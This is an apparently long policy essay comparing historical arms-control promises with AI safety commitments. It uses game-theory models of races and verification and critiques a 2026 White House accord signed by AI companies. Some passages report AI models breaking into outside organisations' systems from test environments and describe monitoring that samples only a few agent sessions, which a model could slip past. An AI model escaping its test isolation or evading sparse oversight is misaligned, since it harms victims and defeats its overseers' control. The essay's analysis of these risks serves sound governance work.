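The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than a hundred nuclear devices in 1958 and none in 1959, although they had signed no agreement to stop. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower had announced that the United States would stop testing for a year, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union held two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

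A large explosion in the atmosphere is almost impossible to hide, because distant instruments record its pressure waves and aircraft can collect its radioactive debris. Small underground explosions are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes, and arguments about them held up the Geneva talks for years. The distinction between a test and an experiment was also unclear when very little energy was released. During the moratorium, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos ran experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and the government decided that these did not count as tests.

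The American and Soviet promises not to test nuclear weapons weakened well before anyone broke them. Eisenhower let the formal American pledge expire at the end of 1959 and said the US was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. That gave Moscow an excuse when it announced at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would test again. It carried out more than 50 tests between 1 September and early November, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

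The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first test in the Soviet series. American instruments detected the Soviet explosions promptly, but Washington had no useful warning during the months it takes to prepare a series of that size. Similarly, an AI model's release is visible, but the training that precedes it is hidden.

The moratorium still had a large effect, because three governments went 34 months without nuclear tests that their weapons laboratories badly wanted. It changed only the timing of some tests, since the governments hurried to test before the 1958 deadline and the Soviet Union made up for lost time in 1961. But the powers soon returned to the subject, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, where detection was hardest.

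### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

In the early 1990s, Washington and Moscow removed thousands of nuclear weapons from service without negotiating a written agreement. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use on the battlefield or in fights at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He urged the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for its agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

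Both sides acted quickly. By May 1992, Moscow had moved its tactical warheads to Russia from the other former Soviet republics. Bush announced in July 1992 that the American withdrawal was complete, and the United States sent about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads to be destroyed. The two countries had taken nine years to negotiate START I, their treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991.

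Nobody verified the cuts, because the initiatives gave neither side a right to inspect the other's stores or even to receive a list of warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000, so nobody could work out what fraction had gone. Since at least 2004, American officials have complained that Russia did not finish eliminating its ground-launched warheads. Russian officials have answered that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill and created no obligations. They are right that the initiatives were not legally binding. The weakness of such pledges is that a government accused of breaking one can deny both the breach and any obligation to comply.

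It helped that the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted to make most of the nuclear cuts they announced in 1991. The American army had little use for short-range weapons in a reunited Germany, and Gorbachev was afraid of losing control of warheads scattered across a collapsing country. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to act at once that he could defend to his generals. The United States and China had similarly overlapping interests when they issued their 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions.

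### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty banning biological weapons has the strongest legal form of the five and the worst breach. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

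The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had little more to do to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with the treaty's official records, but at about the time the treaty came into force, it was building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. By the 1980s, the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

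In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, and Western scientists disagreed for years about who was right. The first inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the cause of the outbreak in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped the victims and found them concentrated in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

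Detection therefore took 14 years, from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection, and the admission took three more. Even then the penalty was light. Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's account with Gorbachev in private because they did not want to wreck their other business with him. Yeltsin agreed to visits by foreign experts in 1992, but the visits stopped within a few years because the parties could not agree on access to military sites. An attempt to add verification to the treaty failed in 2001, when the US rejected the draft.

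Like the hacking pledge, this ban depends on the purpose of an activity. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and an inspector who sees it still has to work out which. Rules on what an AI model is for would have the same problem, but a rule requiring a particular test before release would largely avoid it.

### The five cases together

| Promise | Was it precise? | Could the other side see a breach? | What did a breach cost? | Who had to carry it out at home? |
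|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking pledge, 2015 | Partly: it depended on purpose and on what the government knew | Slowly, on victims' networks | A threat of sanctions beforehand; criminal charges and public blame afterwards | Army and intelligence units, during a reorganisation; some hackers were outside the state |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Yes, to the dollar, though the totals later differed | Yes, in regular trade data | Nothing for years, then an investigation | State-owned and private buyers, some of them unable to comply |
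| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes for large explosions, no for tiny experiments | Quickly for explosions, hardly at all for preparations | The other side resumed testing within two weeks | Weapons laboratories that wanted to test |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Mostly, though Russia denies that they were obligations | Only in part: nobody could count destroyed warheads | Diplomatic complaints | Armed forces under direct orders |
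| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Partly: it depended on purpose | Almost never, until an insider defected | Private pressure and brief inspections | Soviet ministries and institutes that lived off the forbidden work |

Legal form explains very little in these cases. The two binding agreements produced the clearest failures, while the three powers that stopped testing kept promises made in speeches for almost three years. Visibility helps, but the trade deal shows that it is not enough when the other side cannot respond quickly and proportionately. The last column is easy to overlook, but it matters. Armed forces under direct orders could take warheads off ships in months, whereas a Chinese ministry could not order a pandemic to end, and a Soviet institute had good reason to protect its budget.

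Five cases cannot prove any of this. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened in each. A list like this is less likely to include an uneventful promise that two governments kept for 30 years, and it cannot include a breach that nobody discovered. The answers in the table also tend to occur together. Nuclear explosions, for example, are both easy to define and easy to detect, so it is impossible to tell from the moratorium which of the two mattered. Much of the evidence on the hacking pledge, the trade deal and the 1991 initiatives also comes from American officials and companies, who had an interest in finding the other side at fault. The table therefore does not provide a reliable success rate or a basis for calculating how long an AI promise would last.

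### Why states comply

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about what a good record of compliance means. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two legal scholars who had served in the US government, argued optimistically in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. They gave three reasons. Officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to recalculate the national interest each time. Governments negotiate at length and tend to sign what suits them. They also generally accept that they ought to do what they have signed.

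The Chayeses argued that when states fail to keep a treaty, deliberate cheating is seldom the cause. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money, staff or authority to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the treaty allowed. In such cases, they argued, regular reports, consultations, technical help and steady persuasion work better than formal sanctions, which are expensive to impose and which governments rarely use.

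In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom did not dispute states' good record of compliance, but argued that it proves little. If a town sets its speed limit at the speed people already drive, nearly everyone will obey it. That doesn't show that the town needs no police, or that drivers would still comply if it halved the limit. The three defined an agreement's depth as, roughly, how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need heavier penalties to hold. On this view, states comply so well with so little enforcement because most of their agreements are shallow.

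Researchers disagree about whether formal commitments constrain governments, partly because they disagree about the evidence. One test case is an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade, which members can formally accept. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule mostly kept it, and argued that they did so because they had committed to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments already differed from the others before they signed. After accounting for those differences, she found much less sign that the commitment had constrained anyone.

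The five cases partly support each side. The Chayeses could fairly cite the Phase One deal, which set an unrealistic target and coincided with a pandemic, and the hacking pledge, in which "knowingly" and "commercial" left much room for argument. The Soviet weapons programme is much harder for them to explain. Its managers understood the ban and had ample means to obey it, and they built an elaborate civilian cover because they knew they were breaking it. The ban was a deep commitment for Moscow with almost no enforcement, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect cheating under those conditions.

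Those who think promises need penalties have more trouble explaining the test moratorium, a deep promise with no formal penalty. Their best answer is that the risk of the other side resuming tests within weeks, which both sides understood, was itself a penalty. Game theorists have worked out when the fear of losing future cooperation is enough to keep a promise. The 1991 initiatives fit both theories, because the governments wanted to give up the weapons and so had little reason to cheat on most of what they had announced.

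Both theories predict nearly perfect compliance with an AI statement that only encourages companies to be careful. The Chayeses would still see some value in it, because regular meetings can produce shared definitions and officials who know whom to call. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect no laboratory to change what it does, and would worry that governments might mistake the signing for progress.

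The predictions differ if the statement asks for something burdensome, such as outside tests that could delay a frontier model. The Chayeses would expect honest attempts with many faults: disputes over which models count, late reports from an understaffed office, and an American government without the legal power to make a company cooperate. Clearer wording and more staff would then fix much of the trouble. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect both governments to keep the promise while the tests were little burden, but to look for a way out when a delay threatened to give the other side a lead, which better definitions would not prevent.

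An observer could distinguish failures caused by ambiguity or incapacity from those caused by the incentive to cheat by looking at which promises fail. Ambiguity and incapacity should produce scattered failures, many in the first year and some involving minor models. If each side tested all its ordinary models on time and exempted only its most powerful one, the cause would almost certainly be the incentive to cheat.

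## Why a promise without penalties holds or fails

Breaking a promise with no written penalty can still hurt the side that breaks it, because the other side can stop keeping its own. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study whether that loss is large enough to deter cheating. In this two-player game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

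Take two AI developers, or two states, that have promised each other to run a long safety test on every new model before using it. The test costs time, so a party that skips it while the other does not gets ahead. In each round, which might last a month or a generation of models, a party receives one of four payoffs:

| | The other party keeps the promise | The other party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This party keeps the promise | R = 3 | S = −2 |
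| This party cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Suppose each party gets 5 for cheating on a partner who keeps the promise (T), 3 if both keep it (R), 1 if neither does (P), and −2 for keeping it alone (S). These numbers are only illustrations. Their order, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. If the parties play once, each gains by cheating, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the promise and 1 instead of −2 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1, although they could each have had 3.

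A party that expects to meet the other again has more to lose by breaking a promise. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. Impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round both lower d. A government that cares as much about next year as about this one, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the race will be over by then, has a d of 0.9.

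Suppose each party keeps the promise until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then cheats for ever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let k be the detection lag in rounds, so that k = 1 means the honest party notices at the end of the round in which the cheating starts and responds in the next. A party that always keeps the promise receives

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A cheater receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

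T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P·d^k / (1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranged, the condition is

**d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The cheater gains T − R in each round before discovery, and its payoff drops by T − P once it is discovered. Today, it gives the first round after discovery a weight of d^k. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) state the same condition for k = 1 in *Test-then-Punish* and call the result well known.

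With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, the promise holds if discovery takes six rounds, because 0.9^6 is 0.53, but fails if it takes seven, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. A party that always keeps its word gets 30 in total, while a party that cheats gets 28.7 if discovery takes six rounds and 30.9 if it takes seven. The next table shows the results for other numbers.

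| Case | d | (T − R) / (T − P) | Longest lag the promise survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| The future counts for less | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1 round |
| Cheating pays more (T = 7) | 0.9 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| The cheater keeps part of its lead after discovery (P = 2 for the cheater) | 0.9 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| An open race is worse for both (P = −1) | 0.9 | 0.33 | 10 rounds |

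S does not appear in the condition because the cheater never receives it. It matters to the honest party, which gets −2 in every round until it discovers the cheating, and a government that fears this may refuse to promise anything. The threat also works only if S is lower than P. If an open race were worse than keeping the promise alone, a betrayed party would keep running its tests, and the cheater would know that.

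A promise that meets the condition can hold, but it won't necessarily do so. If each party expects the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat, and neither would gain by being the only one to keep the promise. A threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, because governments that fall out usually talk again.

A shorter punishment can be enough if the other side discovers cheating quickly. At d = 0.9, with a lag of one round, a cheater gains 2. Suspending cooperation for the next two rounds deters it, because it would lose 1.8 and then 1.62. With a lag of six rounds, the suspension would have to last 21. Fast detection therefore allows mild penalties, which governments are more likely to carry out.

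### Faster progress and a bigger prize

The lag in the condition is measured in rounds, but inspectors work in months. Suppose a round is the time models take to improve by some fixed amount. If that takes three months, a lag of six rounds gives inspectors a year and a half to find a breach. If progress becomes three times as fast, the same six rounds pass in six months. An inspection schedule that was adequate when the parties signed can then become too slow, even if inspectors work just as they did before.

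Fast progress also makes it more likely that the race will end soon, which lowers d. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models and people play a simulated AI race, gives an example. Two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race ends after each round with a probability of 0.2, so even a perfectly patient company would give the next round a weight of only 0.8. With the payoffs in the first table, a promise would survive a lag of three rounds.

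A promise is most likely to be broken when a party thinks it knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so the promise fails there. If both parties foresee that, they have no reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. A company that believes its next model will decide the race is in roughly this position, even if it has behaved well until then.

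A prize that goes mostly to the winner raises T. At d = 0.9 and T = 21, the promise survives only one round of undetected cheating, and with a higher T it fails even if cheating is discovered immediately. Such a prize also lets the cheater keep some of its gains after discovery, as in the fourth row of the table. Between states, the prize may be the lead itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security even if its own systems get no worse.

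The size of T for AI companies is uncertain. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, and useful ideas spread quickly between them, which suggests a lead of a few months is worth less than talk of a single winner implies. But whether a company cheats depends on what its leaders believe the lead is worth, and they may overestimate or underestimate it.

### What models of AI races add

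*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that some information about a rival can be harmful, whereas the simple game treats all of it as helpful. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make its AI less likely to cause a disaster.

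Suppose two teams each think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the largest possible gap in capability affects who wins as much as dropping every precaution. The model then gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and a 67 per cent chance if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close drops precautions to stay ahead, whereas one that knows it is far ahead can take precautions and still win. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if no team knows any capabilities and 83 per cent if every team knows them all.

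This concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, and an agreement may be able to reveal compliance without revealing capability. A certificate that a company ran a test shows that it kept its promise, but not how capable its model is. A declaration of the computing power used to train a new model reveals both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states that can race or pause, also treats knowing too much about a rival's progress as a hazard. Yet Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to reach, so less information isn't always better.

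*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers choosing between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work, which can end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, safety and self-interest conflict when the probability of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, taking the risk is better for everyone in the model, and above it developers choose safety anyway.

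In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before each race to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but if it agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution may slow it down. Developers then tend to copy whoever is most successful. When safety and self-interest conflict, Han and colleagues found less unsafe work with this option than with punishment alone, partly because the most successful developers work safely only with partners who have also committed. But if punishing a cheater harms the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers that agree and then cheat can survive.

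These results favour promises that are voluntary to make but carry a penalty if broken. Joining the White House accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no penalty. The model also assumes that a developer sees a rival's breach almost at once and can slow that rival down. A government can slow a rival by withholding chips, but it is hard to see how a company could do so without a contract or a court.

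Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), one of several recent models of delay, starts from these remarks. In the model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

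In that model, the lag is the time a firm takes to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until the other follows. If the lag is too long, neither firm will go first and both can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. A company that holds back a model therefore needs a way to prove it quickly. But each firm would rather stop second, once it is sure the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is moderate, more transparency can at first make waiting so attractive that neither firm stops early. Going first becomes safe only when the lag is short enough.

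The same two economists made restraint reversible in a later paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the best model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. What a lag does then depends on how large the risk is:

- If the risk is low, the firms race even if each can soon see what the other is doing.
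- At intermediate risk, they can keep to the pace of safety research, but only if a rival's hidden progress comes to light before a certain cut-off.
- If the risk is high, restraint can hold at any lag, because a firm that races endangers its own profits.

In the middle case, the firm that races in secret keeps its lead. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. When there is a lag, both firms racing remains a stable outcome even at high risk, if each expects the other to race. These results also rest on the assumption that both firms know the risk. Real companies disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is small will see its rivals' caution mainly as an opportunity.

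Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause between two AI powers could last. In the notation used here, the paper's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. The game is played only once, but a cheater may be caught in time for the other side to respond. The smallest chance of being caught that would deter cheating is again (T − R)/(T − P), here about 32 per cent. At that surprisingly low level, a side that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so a government that fears a single success would want much closer monitoring.

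The more troubling result in Gan's example is that a secret project would catch up faster the later it started, because both sides keep adding chips during the pause. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the stopped leader if it started when the pause began, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new work. If it started a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A breach discovered after ten months would leave time to respond if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

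A fixed detection lag becomes more dangerous as computing power grows, even if both sides comply. Closer monitoring can make up for this, but it costs more. With the payoffs and costs that Gan assumes, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not work at all. These figures are less reliable than the general point. They describe a scenario, not a forecast, and depend on assumptions such as computing power doubling every six months.

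### Where the two-player picture misleads

Five of the accord's signatories build frontier models, and China has several other developers. If one of ten companies cheats, each of the other nine has to choose between carrying on without it and abandoning safety tests, which would also punish the eight others that did nothing wrong. Each would also prefer that someone else take on the burden of a milder punishment. The model by Han and colleagues includes such developers, who commit and work safely but leave punishing cheats to others.

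A developer that never promised anything can also put pressure on those that did, as France did to the powers that had stopped nuclear tests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between only the United States and China, and lists this among its limitations because the real race may include companies and smaller states. Companies would also do most of the work covered by a promise between Washington and Beijing, so a government could make the promise honestly and still fail to keep it.

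Parties can also accuse each other wrongly. A Chinese company might release a strong model after declaring little computing power, either because it hid a training run or because its researchers found a better method. In the simple game an honest party never triggers the punishment, but a theorem by Capitaine and colleagues allows for statistical tests that sometimes raise a false alarm. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm ever ends cooperation between two honest parties, the longest average lag at d = 0.9 falls from six rounds to four. This calculation uses the payoffs in the first table, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as the theorem requires.

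A government can reduce false alarms by waiting for better evidence, but that delays its response. False alarms also become more likely as more parties join. If each honest party had a 2 per cent chance of facing a false charge, the chance of at least one would be 4 per cent with two parties and 18 per cent with ten. This is a good reason to avoid a grim trigger. A written query and a short suspension do less damage if the accusation is wrong, and they can still deter violations if detection is quick.

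In the simple game, safety work also only lowers a party's payoff, though in practice it can benefit that party. Customers may trust a tested model more, and an accident usually hurts the company responsible before its rivals. Suppose a test is worth 1 in every round to the party that runs it. R rises to 4 and S to −1, and at d = 0.9 the promise holds with a lag of up to 13 rounds instead of six. If a test is worth between 2 and 3, a company wants to run it as long as its rival does, and a promise helps mainly by reassuring both. Above 3, the company will test whatever its rival does, so compliance is perfect but the promise has no effect.

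Safety measures probably fall at different points in this range. A company has strong reasons to stop its models from leaking customers' data, but weaker reasons to pay for a long test for a rare catastrophe, because most of the people protected are not its customers. Promises are most useful for measures like the second, where they are also hardest to keep.

### What the other side can see

Detection involves collecting evidence, deciding that it amounts to a breach and persuading a government or a company to act. Gan points out that an American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, treated these as separate problems. A satellite picture may arrive in a day, but officials may then argue about it for six months, and a cheater cares about how long the other side takes to respond.

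#### Meetings held

If one side promises to attend a meeting and does not come, the other side knows the same day. A government also gains little by staying away, so this promise easily meets the condition for holding without penalties. However, the other side can see only who came and what they said, not whether anyone acted on it at home.

#### Incidents reported

A government that receives no warning of an incident might still learn of it from a leak, intercepted messages or damage to its own networks. But an accident inside a laboratory that harms nobody abroad could stay secret for years. Silence is also ambiguous, since a government with no incidents and one hiding several would both send no warnings. A duty to report every quarter, even when nothing has happened, would at least make silence a breach, though it would not reveal a false report.

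#### Large training runs declared

Large training runs are easier to observe because they need a lot of equipment. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations, the illustrative threshold in the checkable clause above, would need about 29,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, but a real run might achieve 40 per cent of that because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

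At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 20 megawatts, and the servers and cooling add to that. A site of this size needs a large building, heavy cooling equipment and a high-capacity grid connection. Satellites can photograph much of this, and manufacturers, customs offices and power companies have records of the rest. Another government has a fair chance of knowing that the site exists before training begins.

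It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. The same 29,000 chips could be training one large model, training 20 small ones or answering customers' questions, and the building would look much the same. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, finishing the run in a year with about 8,000. Chips of this type can work about twice as fast at a lower precision, which would halve that number if the method worked well enough. The developer could split the work between several sites or move it to rented chips in a third country. The largest AI data centres hold far more than 29,000 chips, so a forbidden run might occupy only part of a site that everyone knows about.

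Inspections can also come too late. If inspectors visit every six months, a developer could start a 100-day training run after one visit and finish before the next. Records that the developer cannot easily alter would let inspectors find the run afterwards, but by then the model would exist. An agreement would therefore need some rule for models that developers have already trained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers several of the difficult steps in checking how a site uses its chips, including "compute accounting". Inspectors would compare the work that the chips could have done with the work that the site's owner has declared, and ask about any large difference. They could also repeat a small sample of the declared work on chips that they trust. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so a strict comparison may raise a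 false alarm about an honest developer, while a loose one may miss a dishonest developer's breach.

A verifier can also use chips that record their own activity, if it trusts the chips. Each side would worry that the other had built in a secret way to falsify the record or to spy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers how to find such hardware backdoors in large numbers of chips. It also discusses how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state. An engineer could reveal a secret run that instruments would miss, just as an insider revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a promise should not depend on when such a person decides to speak.

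*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods of verification were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. Verification therefore depends largely on whether governments choose to allow that access. Two governments willing to admit inspectors could start by checking chip counts and records, long before anyone perfects a tamper-proof chip. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any public sign of that willingness.

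Governments have a serious reason to hesitate over inspections. Inspectors who count chips also learn where the chips are, how the other side connects them and how close it is to its next model. This information would help a government plan a cyberattack or a bombing raid. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare for this reason, but leaves the security risk out of the calculation of how long a pause could last. Including it would give a shorter pause and strengthen the case for methods that reveal little beyond compliance, such as a neutral inspector who reports only whether the total is below a limit.

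Between companies, the hidden period is the time a developer uses a new model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company, because a rival then has less time to build a secret lead. This would be easier to arrange than foreign inspections, since the companies could agree on an evaluator they all trust to keep commercial secrets.

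#### Humans in control of weapons

The clause on weapons is the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks identical to one that does not, and the difference may be a software setting that a technician can change in minutes. An inspector could examine the software and still not know how it would be set the next day. Even after an attack, the other side could not see whether an officer had approved it. A commander who approved a machine's recommendation after two seconds could truthfully say that a human had been involved.

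Records of each decision would help if both armies kept them and could show that nobody had altered them. But the records would also reveal how each army chooses its targets, so neither would willingly show them to the other. A violation of this promise could therefore go undetected for an unknown time, possibly longer than a war lasts.

In a crisis, the temptation to break this promise (T) rises because faster decisions could win a battle. At the same time, each side has less reason to care about later cooperation, so the weight it gives to the future (d) falls.

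## What six companies signed at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus a page of signatures. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, puts its length at 308 words. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. President Trump also signed, though the accord assigns no task to any federal agency.

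Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies build AI models and rent out computers that run other developers' models. Two of the signatures are a little odd. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the directors who have to supervise its models presumably sit on SpaceX's board. Nvidia signed although the accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models and has no clause on chip sales.

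The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put four layers of controls in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks, objected that nobody can prove such a sentence false. The negotiator would have struck both words from a CFIUS agreement, and found "will" only where the companies promise to meet. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also wrote near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that did nothing would therefore break its word, though one that did very little might not.

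### The four layers

The signatories gave each layer a single sentence, so some of the entries below are inferences from how such checks usually work.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Tests and logs of a model in training and in use | Warnings of dangerous capabilities or unintended behaviour | The staff who build and run the model |
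| Internal checking team | Records of how the controls perform | A list of faults, and repairs | Managers and the board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Whatever records and access the company grants | An assessment of whether the controls work as intended | The company and its board committee |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors | Instructions to fix problems | The directors |

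Under the first layer, a company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. But the signatories set no level of capability at which a company must act. If tests showed that a new model could find and exploit flaws in hospital software without help, the company would have done what the first layer calls for. It could then delay, restrict or sell the model, and could argue that any of these is consistent with the accord.

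The same layer contains the accord's only specific promise about results, which is that companies will ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed test failures of their own, as Mascellino recounts. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the rest because a break-in has a victim, although some of the organisations never noticed the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Because the models escaped from tests, a company that tests more without isolating its models better could cause more accidents.

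The internal checking team knows the systems better than any outside inspector and can examine them every day, but its budget and promotions depend on the executives who want to launch the model. The accord does not bar the people who built the controls from serving on the team. An engineer who finds a serious fault two days before a release would have to persuade a manager whose bonus may depend on meeting the release date.

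For the third layer, a company can choose either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its procedures, while an evaluator tests what a model can do. Under the accord, either one assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose the control is a program that scans one in every hundred sessions of the company's AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) for signs of hacking. An honest auditor could confirm that the program does this and write a favourable report, even though nobody had checked the other 99 sessions.

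Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, says in MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need the underlying records, including the training data, the changes to a model over time and what it did after deployment. The signatories did not promise access to these records. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies routinely rely on independent audits. But an AI auditor under the accord has only a contract with the company that pays it, while the auditor of an American public company also works to standards that the client did not write, signs an opinion that investors can read, and answers to a regulator.

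Unlike the auditor and the checking team, directors can tell a chief executive to fix a fault or postpone a launch. A written warning also makes it hard for them to claim later that nobody told them, which may be this layer's most useful effect. But directors meet only a few times a year and depend on summaries, and the signatories did not define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so committee members who blocked his plans could lose their seats.

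### What the accord leaves out

Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027, three weeks before a company releases a model, that the company's system for detecting break-ins does not work. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure that the company repairs the system. The committee can let the release go ahead before the repair without breaking any clause, because the accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. The public learns nothing, since companies have no duty to publish audit results. If the news leaks, there is no penalty, and no agency is responsible for looking into it.

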